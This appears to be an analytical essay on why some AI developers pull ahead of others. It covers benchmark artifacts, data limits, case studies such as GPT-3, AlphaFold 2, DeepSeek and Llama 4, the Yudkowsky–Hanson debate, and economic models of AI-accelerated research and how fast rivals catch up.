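Changing the format of the questions had a similar effect. On ARC Challenge, the set of school science questions, newer models had no advantage when the researchers compared the probabilities of the full answers, but led by 12 points when the models had to choose from a list of options. On MMLU, switching from multiple choice to comparing full answers nearly eliminated the lead. So the newer models were mostly better at the multiple-choice format, and did not necessarily know more.

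The mathematics result is harder to interpret because working through 600,000 problems may teach mathematics as well as the format of a test. Equal scores afterwards therefore don't prove that the newer models' original lead was false, but they do suggest that a rival could have closed the gap with little extra training. The study covers only models released by 2024, so it can't show how much preparation contributes to the leads of 2026.

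Snell and colleagues found that fine-tuning can also make an ability appear in weaker models. Among the older models, MMLU scores began to rise above guessing at about 1.3 × 10²² FLOP. After fine-tuning on 64,000 examples, the rise began at 5.6 × 10²⁰ FLOP, about 23 times lower. The original threshold remained when Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues used the Brier score, a gentler measure, so harsh scoring did not explain it. A company could therefore appear to achieve a breakthrough at a certain model size because it added suitable practice questions.

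*Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) supports the main point with a method that needs no practice material. It uses reinforcement learning to familiarise each model with a test before comparing scores. The same models had ranked differently on two sets of math problems, GSM8K and MathQA, and the two rankings agreed much better afterwards.

Ordinary checks for leaked questions cannot detect whether training has given a model extensive practice in the kind of work a test measures. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) describes a thorough check that compares 1,535 training tasks for AI agents with 3,251 test items, looking for identical passages, near-copies and similar meanings. A set of tasks could pass even this check and still give the model such practice.

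### When good text runs short

Chinchilla's ratio implies that the amount of text needed for training grows quickly with model size. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated that a model with 1 trillion parameters would need about 21 trillion tokens and 1.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The largest runs had probably reached that scale by 2025. The web collection behind DCLM-Baseline contains 24 trillion tokens, including many near-duplicates. Keeping the best tenth leaves 2.4 trillion, so a run on 21 trillion tokens would have to go through the selected text about nine times. Developers with the most compute therefore face the hardest choice between quality and quantity, although a looser filter may suit their larger models.

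Developers can also use language models to generate training text. Nemotron-CC, a collection of 6.3 trillion tokens, includes 1.9 trillion that a language model produced by rewording web pages. The model reworded the lowest-quality pages once and the best ones in five different styles. In the BETR study, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 60.8% on MMLU when trained on unfiltered Nemotron-CC and 54.6% when trained on the unfiltered web collection. The rewording probably helped, but the two collections also differ in how their makers processed pages and removed duplicates.

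Having a model reword a page can present the same facts in more ways, but it can't reliably add facts that neither the page nor the model contains. That would give an advantage to companies with private material, such as licensed archives or records of people using their products. The size of this advantage is unknown, because most developers keep their training data secret and outsiders can't train the same network with and without the private material.

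## Why do teams with similar ideas and resources get different results?

Mertens and colleagues' regression on 809 models showed that computing power and data leave much of the difference between teams unexplained. People usually explain the rest by saying that the winners committed early to an expensive idea, chose better experiments, had better engineers, concentrated their effort, kept their methods secret or hired the best people. Such explanations are easy to fit to any winner, so the useful cases are those in which the teams had something important in common. Google and OpenAI had the same network design in 2017, and about a hundred groups had the same protein data in 2020. In 2025, DeepSeek did well with relatively few chips and Meta did badly with many, although both could read the same research.

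### Google invented the transformer, but OpenAI scaled it first

Eight researchers at Google introduced the transformer in *Attention Is All You Need* in June 2017. They built it for translation and trained the larger of their two models for three and a half days on eight GPUs. Anyone could copy the design, and OpenAI used it in 2018 for the first GPT, which had 117 million parameters. By May 2020 OpenAI had built GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters and used about 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP of training.

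Google had the money, chips and skill to do the same. Its T5 model of October 2019 had 11 billion parameters, seven times as many as GPT-2. A month after GPT-3, another Google team reported training a translation model with 600 billion parameters in four days on 2,048 of the company's own chips, though only a small part of the model was active for each token.

Google mainly judged its language models by their scores after fine-tuning on each task, while OpenAI cared more about what a model could do without any fine-tuning. By Google's standard, GPT-3 looked like a poor investment. On SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, GPT-3 scored 71.8 with a few examples in its prompt, while the fine-tuned T5 scored about 89, even though GPT-3 had used nearly ten times as much training compute.

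OpenAI also had reasons to expect that training on prediction alone would produce capable models. Its 2017 network had learned to track sentiment just from predicting the text of Amazon reviews. Ilya Sutskever, then the company's chief scientist, said in a 2023 podcast interview that he and his colleagues saw the transformer's value the day after its paper came out. Kaplan and colleagues' scaling laws, published in January 2020, let the company forecast that performance would keep improving as models grew. Microsoft had invested $1 billion six months earlier and supplied the computers.

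This is fairly good evidence that early commitment mattered, although Sutskever was speaking after the bet had succeeded. Google employed people who wanted to make a similar bet. In 2020 it described Meena, a chatbot with 2.6 billion parameters, but The Wall Street Journal later reported that executives had refused its creators' requests to release it. One of those creators, Noam Shazeer, who had also co-invented the transformer, left in 2021. So the companies differed less in their ideas than in what they were willing to fund and release.

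### AlphaFold 2 and a hundred groups with the same data

Proteins are chains of amino acids that fold into complicated shapes. Every two years, a contest called CASP asks teams to predict shapes that laboratories have measured but not yet published. About a hundred groups entered CASP14 in 2020. AlphaFold 2, from Google's DeepMind, had a median score of 92.4 out of 100. Its typical error in the position of a protein's backbone was 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of a carbon atom. The next best method's typical error was 2.8 ångströms.

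DeepMind trained AlphaFold 2 on about 170,000 known protein structures and large collections of protein sequences, all of them public. It estimated that training took computing power equivalent to roughly 100 to 200 GPUs running for a few weeks, not counting earlier experiments. That was more than many university groups could afford, but far less than GPT-3's training run used.

The best account of the cause is the 2021 *Nature* paper by John Jumper and his colleagues at DeepMind. They removed parts of the system one at a time and found that many of them contributed to its accuracy. One was a method for getting more out of the public data. The network predicted the structures of about 350,000 proteins that nobody had measured, then trained on its more confident predictions as well as the measured structures.

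Luck is an unlikely explanation, because DeepMind had also come first in 2018 with a different design. After that win, the biologist Mohammed AlQuraishi wrote that about ten people had beaten perhaps a few hundred researchers with decades of experience. He blamed the way academic science divides its effort among many small competing groups. His explanation is plausible, but the contest doesn't test it, because DeepMind's team also had more computing power and professional engineers.

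### DeepSeek with few chips, Meta with many

DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 on 20 January 2025. R1 scored 79.8% on the AIME mathematics competition, and OpenAI's o1 scored 79.2%, but R1 scored four points lower than o1 on a set of graduate-level science questions. DeepSeek had trained the underlying model, V3, on 2,048 GPUs in about two months, for $5.6 million at $2 per GPU-hour.

That price covers only V3's training run, not earlier research and experiments. SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research firm, estimated that DeepSeek had access to about 50,000 recent Nvidia GPUs. Meta had planned to own 350,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips by the end of 2024. DeepSeek therefore had far less computing power than Meta, but much more than you would guess from the price.

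DeepSeek's technical report describes in detail how the company used its computing power. Its H800 chips, which Nvidia made for China under American export rules, exchanged data more slowly than the standard version. DeepSeek wrote software that moved data between chips while they were calculating. It also did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones, and used only a small share of the model's parameters for each token.

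High-Flyer, the investment fund behind DeepSeek, had also assembled about 10,000 Nvidia chips before the United States restricted their sale in 2022. In a 2024 interview with the Chinese outlet 36Kr, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said that staff could use the cluster without asking permission. OpenAI's credit system is stricter. Liang also said that an important change to the attention mechanism had started as one young researcher's idea. But he did not present a small budget as an advantage. Transformer's *The many contradictions of Jensen Huang* quotes him saying, "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem."

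DeepSeek also knew that the approach could work, because OpenAI had released a preview of o1 in September 2024. *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026) says that results from a project called RLSlow first convinced OpenAI in mid-2023 that it could scale up reasoning models. OpenAI took more than a year to go from those results to a release, and DeepSeek published a comparable model four months later. We don't know when DeepSeek started, but a follower can skip many of the alternatives that the leader had to rule out.

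Meta had nearly the opposite experience. On 5 April 2025, it released two Llama 4 models, Scout and Maverick, and announced a much larger one, Behemoth, which it never released. Behemoth used 288 billion parameters for each token. If Meta trained it on all 30 trillion tokens it described, the compute formula gives about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, around 16 times the figure for DeepSeek-V3.

Meta claimed only that Maverick was comparable to DeepSeek's latest V3 on reasoning and coding. It also advertised second place on LMArena, a site where users vote between anonymous answers, but it had entered a version tuned for conversation. The version that people could download ranked 32nd. Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, who had not run the Llama team, later told the Financial Times that the team had "fudged a little bit" by using different models for different tests.

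The most detailed explanation of Behemoth's failure comes from SemiAnalysis, and Meta has not confirmed it. The team saved computation by dividing long texts into blocks and limiting attention between them, which made it harder for the model to follow an argument from one block to the next. According to SemiAnalysis, Meta lacked the tests to detect this early. The team also changed how it assigned tokens to the model's experts partway through the run, and nobody had clear authority to settle design disagreements.

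Meta could train strong models. Its Llama 3.1, released in July 2024, used about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP and matched leading closed models on many tests. Nine months later, the company did worse relative to its competitors, despite using more compute.

### How the explanations fare

Early commitment could explain why GPT-3 and DeepSeek succeeded, but Behemoth was also an expensive commitment and did not succeed. A large bet puts a team ahead only when the idea is good, and otherwise wastes more money than a cautious one. Whether early commitment explains a team's success therefore depends on whether the team had good reason to make the bet.

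Judgement about which experiments to run is a more plausible explanation. Suppose a team has 200 ideas, ten of which would work, and enough compute to test 20. A team that chose at random would find one good idea on average. Researchers whose choices were three times as likely to work would find three with the same compute. OpenAI's small-scale forecasts, DeepMind's willingness to abandon a winning design and Meta's reported lack of suitable tests all fit this explanation.

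Some direct evidence also suggests that resources don't replace judgement. In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, Peter Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents the main research questions of two unpublished papers, along with six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing and model use. The agents had some ideas that expert reviewers found impressive, but dropped them after tests on poor or artificial data. They ended with more than half of their model budget unspent. The original authors rejected both of the agents' papers, but they knew that AI had written them, and two papers are a small sample.

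Good engineering can produce a large lead without a breakthrough, because small efficiency gains multiply. A team that makes ten independent choices, each raising compute efficiency by 20%, becomes 6.2 times as efficient as its rival. By Mertens and colleagues' formula, that would raise a score from 50% to 65%. Gundlach and colleagues found that real improvements overlap, so the actual gain would be smaller. AlphaFold 2 and DeepSeek-V3 both fit this pattern of many modest advantages.

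Concentrating effort has a mixed record. In *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, Brockman told Kantrowitz that OpenAI didn't have enough compute even for its two main priorities, a personal assistant and an AI that solves hard problems. The company gave up video generation. The Irish Times reports that its image and video teams had already felt short of resources, and that Sam Altman declared a "code red" over ChatGPT in December 2025 after Google's Gemini 3 beat OpenAI's models. According to Reporter.gr's *OpenAI εναντίον Anthropic*, Anthropic then took the lead in 2026, and OpenAI presented GPT-6 Astra as retaking it. Concentration may have helped OpenAI recover, but the company was also concentrating on language models when it fell behind.

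Secrecy explains little about which teams took the lead. OpenAI built GPT-3 on a published design, and DeepSeek published its own methods. The effect of hiring is harder to assess. Google employed the inventors of the transformer, but OpenAI still overtook it. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said his company relied largely on young graduates of Chinese universities. At Meta, Business Insider found in May 2025 that only three of the 14 people who wrote the first Llama paper still worked there. Losing them may have hurt Llama 4, but Llama 3.1 succeeded after many of them had left.

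| Explanation | GPT-3 | AlphaFold 2 | DeepSeek | Llama 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early, costly commitment | Supports | Weak support, since training was cheap | Supports | Contradicts |
| Judgement about experiments | Supports | Supports | Supports | Supports, if SemiAnalysis is right |
| Engineering | Weak support, since Google's was as good | Supports | Strongly supports | Supports, if SemiAnalysis is right |
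| Concentrated effort | Supports | Supports | Unclear, since staff could follow their own ideas | Unclear |
| Secrecy | Contradicts | Unclear | Contradicts | Unclear |
| Hiring | Contradicts | Supports, since the team combined AI and biology | Contradicts the need for famous staff | Weak support, since key staff had left |

Judgement comes out best, but partly because it is so flexible. Anyone can call a choice good judgement once it has worked.

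### Why stories of success mislead

Survivorship bias arises when people study only the winners. Suppose that 80 of 100 teams put all their resources into one idea, the other 20 divide theirs among several, and 5% of each group succeed. Four of the five winners will have committed to a single idea, but so will 76 of the 95 losers, which is also 80%. A book about only the winners could still present boldness as the reason they succeeded.

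OpenAI's history shows why unsuccessful projects matter too. While it was developing GPT-2 and GPT-3, it was also pursuing robotics, and in 2019 its robot hand learned to manipulate a Rubik's Cube. It later closed the robotics team, partly because data were so hard to get. Its language models changed the field, although both efforts had the same leaders and reflected a similar taste for bold projects.

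Explanations can also change after the result is known. In 1975, the psychologist Barry Staw asked small groups of students to forecast a company's finances, then told them at random that they had done well or badly. Those who believed they had done well remembered their groups as more united, more motivated and better at communicating. Interviews with successful AI teams are open to the same error. People credit Google's freedom to explore for the transformer, but also blame it for the company's failure to scale the transformer up. After Llama 3.1, a reporter visiting Meta would probably have heard that the company was very well organised.

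A fair comparison of teams would have to start before anyone knew the results. Researchers would list every team attempting something, including those likely to fail without publicity, and record their chips, data, staff and reasons for each major decision. They would also measure the compute used for all research as well as for the final run. They would need repeated runs, because if only one of ten equal teams succeeded, it could easily have been lucky. The best comparison would give several teams the same goal, data and computers.

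The NanoGPT speedrun is a small-scale public contest to train a language model to a fixed loss as fast as possible, using eight H100 GPUs and a fixed source of text. Between 2024 and 2025, participants cut the time from 45 minutes to less than three. Participants could use all previously published improvements, so the contest is better at showing how small gains accumulate than at ranking the contestants. No one has run a comparable contest for leading models, where each attempt could cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

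### Yudkowsky and Hanson on whether one project could pull far ahead

A lead gained partly by luck might still help a team stay ahead. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, and Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, debated an extreme version of this idea on the blog *Overcoming Bias* in 2008. Yudkowsky argued that a single AI project could improve itself so quickly that it left the rest of the world behind. Hanson thought improvements would spread and the world would advance more or less together.

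People have improved their tools and knowledge enormously while their brains stayed almost the same. Yudkowsky argued that an AI that could redesign itself would also improve its own ability to make improvements, so past rates of progress would be a poor guide. He compared this to the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942. Each neutron led to an average of 1.0006 new ones, so the reaction doubled about every two minutes. If the average had been slightly below 1, the reaction would have died out. Similarly, two AI projects could differ only slightly in quality and have completely different outcomes.

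He also doubted that rivals could keep up by copying, because it would be hard to transfer what was learned between AI systems with different designs, and the leading team might not want to share its discoveries. He pointed to the human brain as evidence that a small change in design can have huge effects, since it is only a few times larger than a chimpanzee's and built in much the same way.

Hanson replied that farming and industry each made the world economy grow many times faster, but no village or factory took over the world, because others copied, bought or traded for the improvements. He also expected intelligence to depend on many small pieces of knowledge rather than a few deep insights about design. He thought no project could produce all of these pieces alone, so one that traded with others would do better than one that worked in isolation.

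Hanson tested Yudkowsky's argument by imagining a company whose tools made it better at building tools. Douglas Engelbart's laboratory had tried to do this with computers in the 1960s. It produced the mouse and many other features of modern computing, but other organisations adopted them, and the laboratory never got far ahead.

Evidence from language models partly supports both Yudkowsky and Hanson. The models have a fairly simple general design, as Yudkowsky expected, but they needed trillions of words of other people's writing, which is closer to Hanson's view. The leading developers are also large companies that sell to their rivals, not isolated projects.

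### Is the feedback strong enough to sustain itself?

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) turned Yudkowsky's question into something researchers could measure. They credit him with popularising the term "recursive self-improvement", but because people use it inconsistently, they ask instead about self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI progress would keep speeding up even if the number of researchers and the amount of compute stopped growing.

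In their basic model, A is algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when a developer needs half the compute to reach the same ability. C is the ability of the resulting AI systems. Progress speeds itself up if

(effect of A on new improvements) + (effect of C on new improvements) × (effect of A on C) > 1

Each effect is an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%. The first elasticity is usually well below 1 in other industries, because people find the easy improvements first. The product of the elasticities represents the new loop, in which better methods produce more capable AI, which helps find better methods.

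Suppose efficiency rises by 10%. If new improvements then arrive 12% faster, the ratio of the two is about 1.2 and growth speeds up. If they arrive only 8% faster, the ratio is about 0.8 and growth slows unless the company adds people or chips. The threshold between speeding up and slowing down is a ratio of 1, as it was in Fermi's reactor.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the feedback from AI to AI research would be self-sustaining if each additional point on Epoch's index made the research at least 15% more productive. The actual figure has been about 9% since coding agents arrived. If these gains compound, a year of progress at Epoch's pace of 14 points would make research 3.3 times as productive, but it would need to be about seven times as productive. They conclude that the feedback isn't yet self-sustaining, though it has been getting stronger. The 9% rests on engineers' reports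 of how much AI helps them, so it could easily be wrong.

Cunningham and colleagues also expect temporary spurts of progress, because AI will help with some parts of research more than others. If training needs two processes that each use half the compute, and AI makes one of them ten times as efficient, training as a whole becomes only 1.8 times as efficient. No further improvement in that process could raise the overall gain past 2 times. A company's progress might leap for a few months and then slow down until the company improved the other process.

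If only one company has a useful AI research assistant, it will progress faster than it otherwise would, even if the effect is below the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration. Even self-sustaining acceleration would not separate the companies if they all had equally good assistants.

### What leading developers gain from their own models

METR's review of Anthropic gives the strongest evidence so far that AI speeds up its own development. According to *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* in The Indian Express, the company's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speedup.

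Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributes about 80% of the speed-up to AI, though with a lot of uncertainty. On those figures, Anthropic without AI's help would have been about 1.2 times as fast as before. METR's wider range for the speed-up is 1.3 to 3 times. METR also warned that its measure favours tasks that are easy to check and that progress may have been unusually slow in the earlier period.

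The result surprised some well-informed people, including the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. But it doesn't contradict Cunningham and colleagues, because Anthropic's compute was still growing, and a company that doubles its pace with help from AI can still slow down if it stops adding chips.

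Anthropic's employees can use AI models that its rivals don't have. The company finished training three unreleased models between July and October 2026. In informal polls, employees who used its most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive, twice the gain they had reported with Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR gave these polls very little weight, and people who write code faster may still have to wait for experiments to finish.

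OpenAI makes a similar claim about early access. Liberty (2026), in *Living One Model Ahead*, quotes Thibault Sottiaux, who leads its coding agent Codex, calling Astra "probably our biggest competitive advantage" before its general release. He said it had let his team bring some product plans forward by six months, though he had an obvious interest in praising the model. InfoCity's *OpenAI представила GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that earlier models played a substantial role in training Astra.

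People still supply most of the important ideas. In OpenAI's November 2026 review, agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. But according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*, its staff mostly credited people with the key ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. Post-training and safety researchers credited people with all of them. Pretraining researchers said they had developed some ideas with Codex, and one said it had suggested important ones.

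Credit for ideas is hard to assign, because a person may claim an idea that grew out of an agent's experiment. One researcher doubted that people's advantage over agents in research taste would last long. If teams differ because of their judgement, agents that lack it will help every company with routine work but leave the differences between companies in place.

Compute could limit the benefit as well. In September, OpenAI cautioned that overall progress probably wouldn't keep pace with measures such as the amount of code its researchers write. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents* reports that the company was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday by mid-August, and that the supply of compute might increasingly determine how fast it could run experiments. If agents produced more ideas than a company could test, its chips would become more valuable,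 and the company with the most chips would have an advantage.

### How quickly rivals catch up

Liberty asks whether a private lead grows faster than it spreads. A simple formula makes the question precise:

change in lead per year = (r − d) × lead

Here r is the rate at which the lead adds to itself, and d is the rate at which rivals close it. If r is 0.5 and d is 1, a two-month lead shrinks to 1.2 months after a year. If the rates are swapped, the lead grows to 3.3 months. Nobody has measured either rate well, but plenty of evidence shows that d is not small.

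Publication is the most obvious way for other teams to catch up. AlphaFold 2's success in a protein-structure prediction contest became public in November 2020, and DeepMind outlined its method at the contest. DeepMind's lead looked enormous, but by July 2021 David Baker's group at the University of Washington had used some of those ideas to build RoseTTAFold, which came close to the same accuracy. Other researchers later reproduced AlphaFold 2's training in an open project called OpenFold.

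Researchers also carry methods with them when they change companies. All eight inventors of the transformer had left Google by 2023, and one of them, Łukasz Kaiser, went to OpenAI. Former senior staff of OpenAI founded Anthropic, which later overtook it. Two of the researchers behind Meta's first Llama model helped found the French company Mistral. These moves spread knowledge, but the company that loses the people also loses some of what they know, so the moves can change who leads without narrowing the gap between the leader and the rest.

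Distillation, which trains one model on another's answers, lets a rival copy a model's results without knowing the method behind them. DeepSeek used reinforcement learning to bring a 32-billion-parameter model from Alibaba to 47.0% on AIME, but training the same model on R1's answers brought it to 72.6%. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had evidence that DeepSeek had distilled its models. DeepSeek later denied doing so deliberately, but said that the web pages in V3's training data included text written by OpenAI's models. In *AI #192* (October 2026), thezvi reported large-scale fraudulent distillation and said that OpenAI had fixed a flaw in the service customers use to access its models.

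Distillation has limits. Arnav Gudibande and colleagues found in 2023 that small models trained on ChatGPT's answers copied its style convincingly but gained little in knowledge or reasoning. R1's answers were more useful for training, partly because they included the model's full reasoning, which OpenAI had hidden in o1. A company can also slow distillation by not releasing its best model.

Rivals can buy access to the models that are on sale. Liberty cites a report that Meta spends billions of dollars a year on Claude. Meta therefore gets much of the same research help as Anthropic, but from models at least one version behind those Anthropic uses itself.

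Estimates vary on how far Chinese developers are behind. DeepSeek put its V4 model three to six months behind the leaders, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), while One Useful Thing's *The twilight of the chatbots* puts the typical lag for Chinese open models at 6 to 12 months. Transformer estimates that American companies have about ten times as much compute as Chinese developers and lead them by about seven months. If a tenfold advantage in compute produces only a seven-month lead, methods must be spreading quickly, as Hanson predicted. The lead has also kept changing among the American companies.

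The same lag in months leaves a larger capability gap when progress is faster. If leading models gain 14 points a year on Epoch's index, a rival six months behind trails by 7 points. If everyone moved twice as fast and the rival still took six months to copy each advance, it would trail by 14.

The leading companies may also be getting better at keeping secrets. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the company's heavy redactions of METR's report. He said the information was commercially sensitive and that explaining what was behind the speed-up in AI development would risk "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster." Google published the transformer within months of inventing it, but a method of similar importance could now take much longer to reach rivals,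 and outsiders might not learn for years why one company had pulled ahead.
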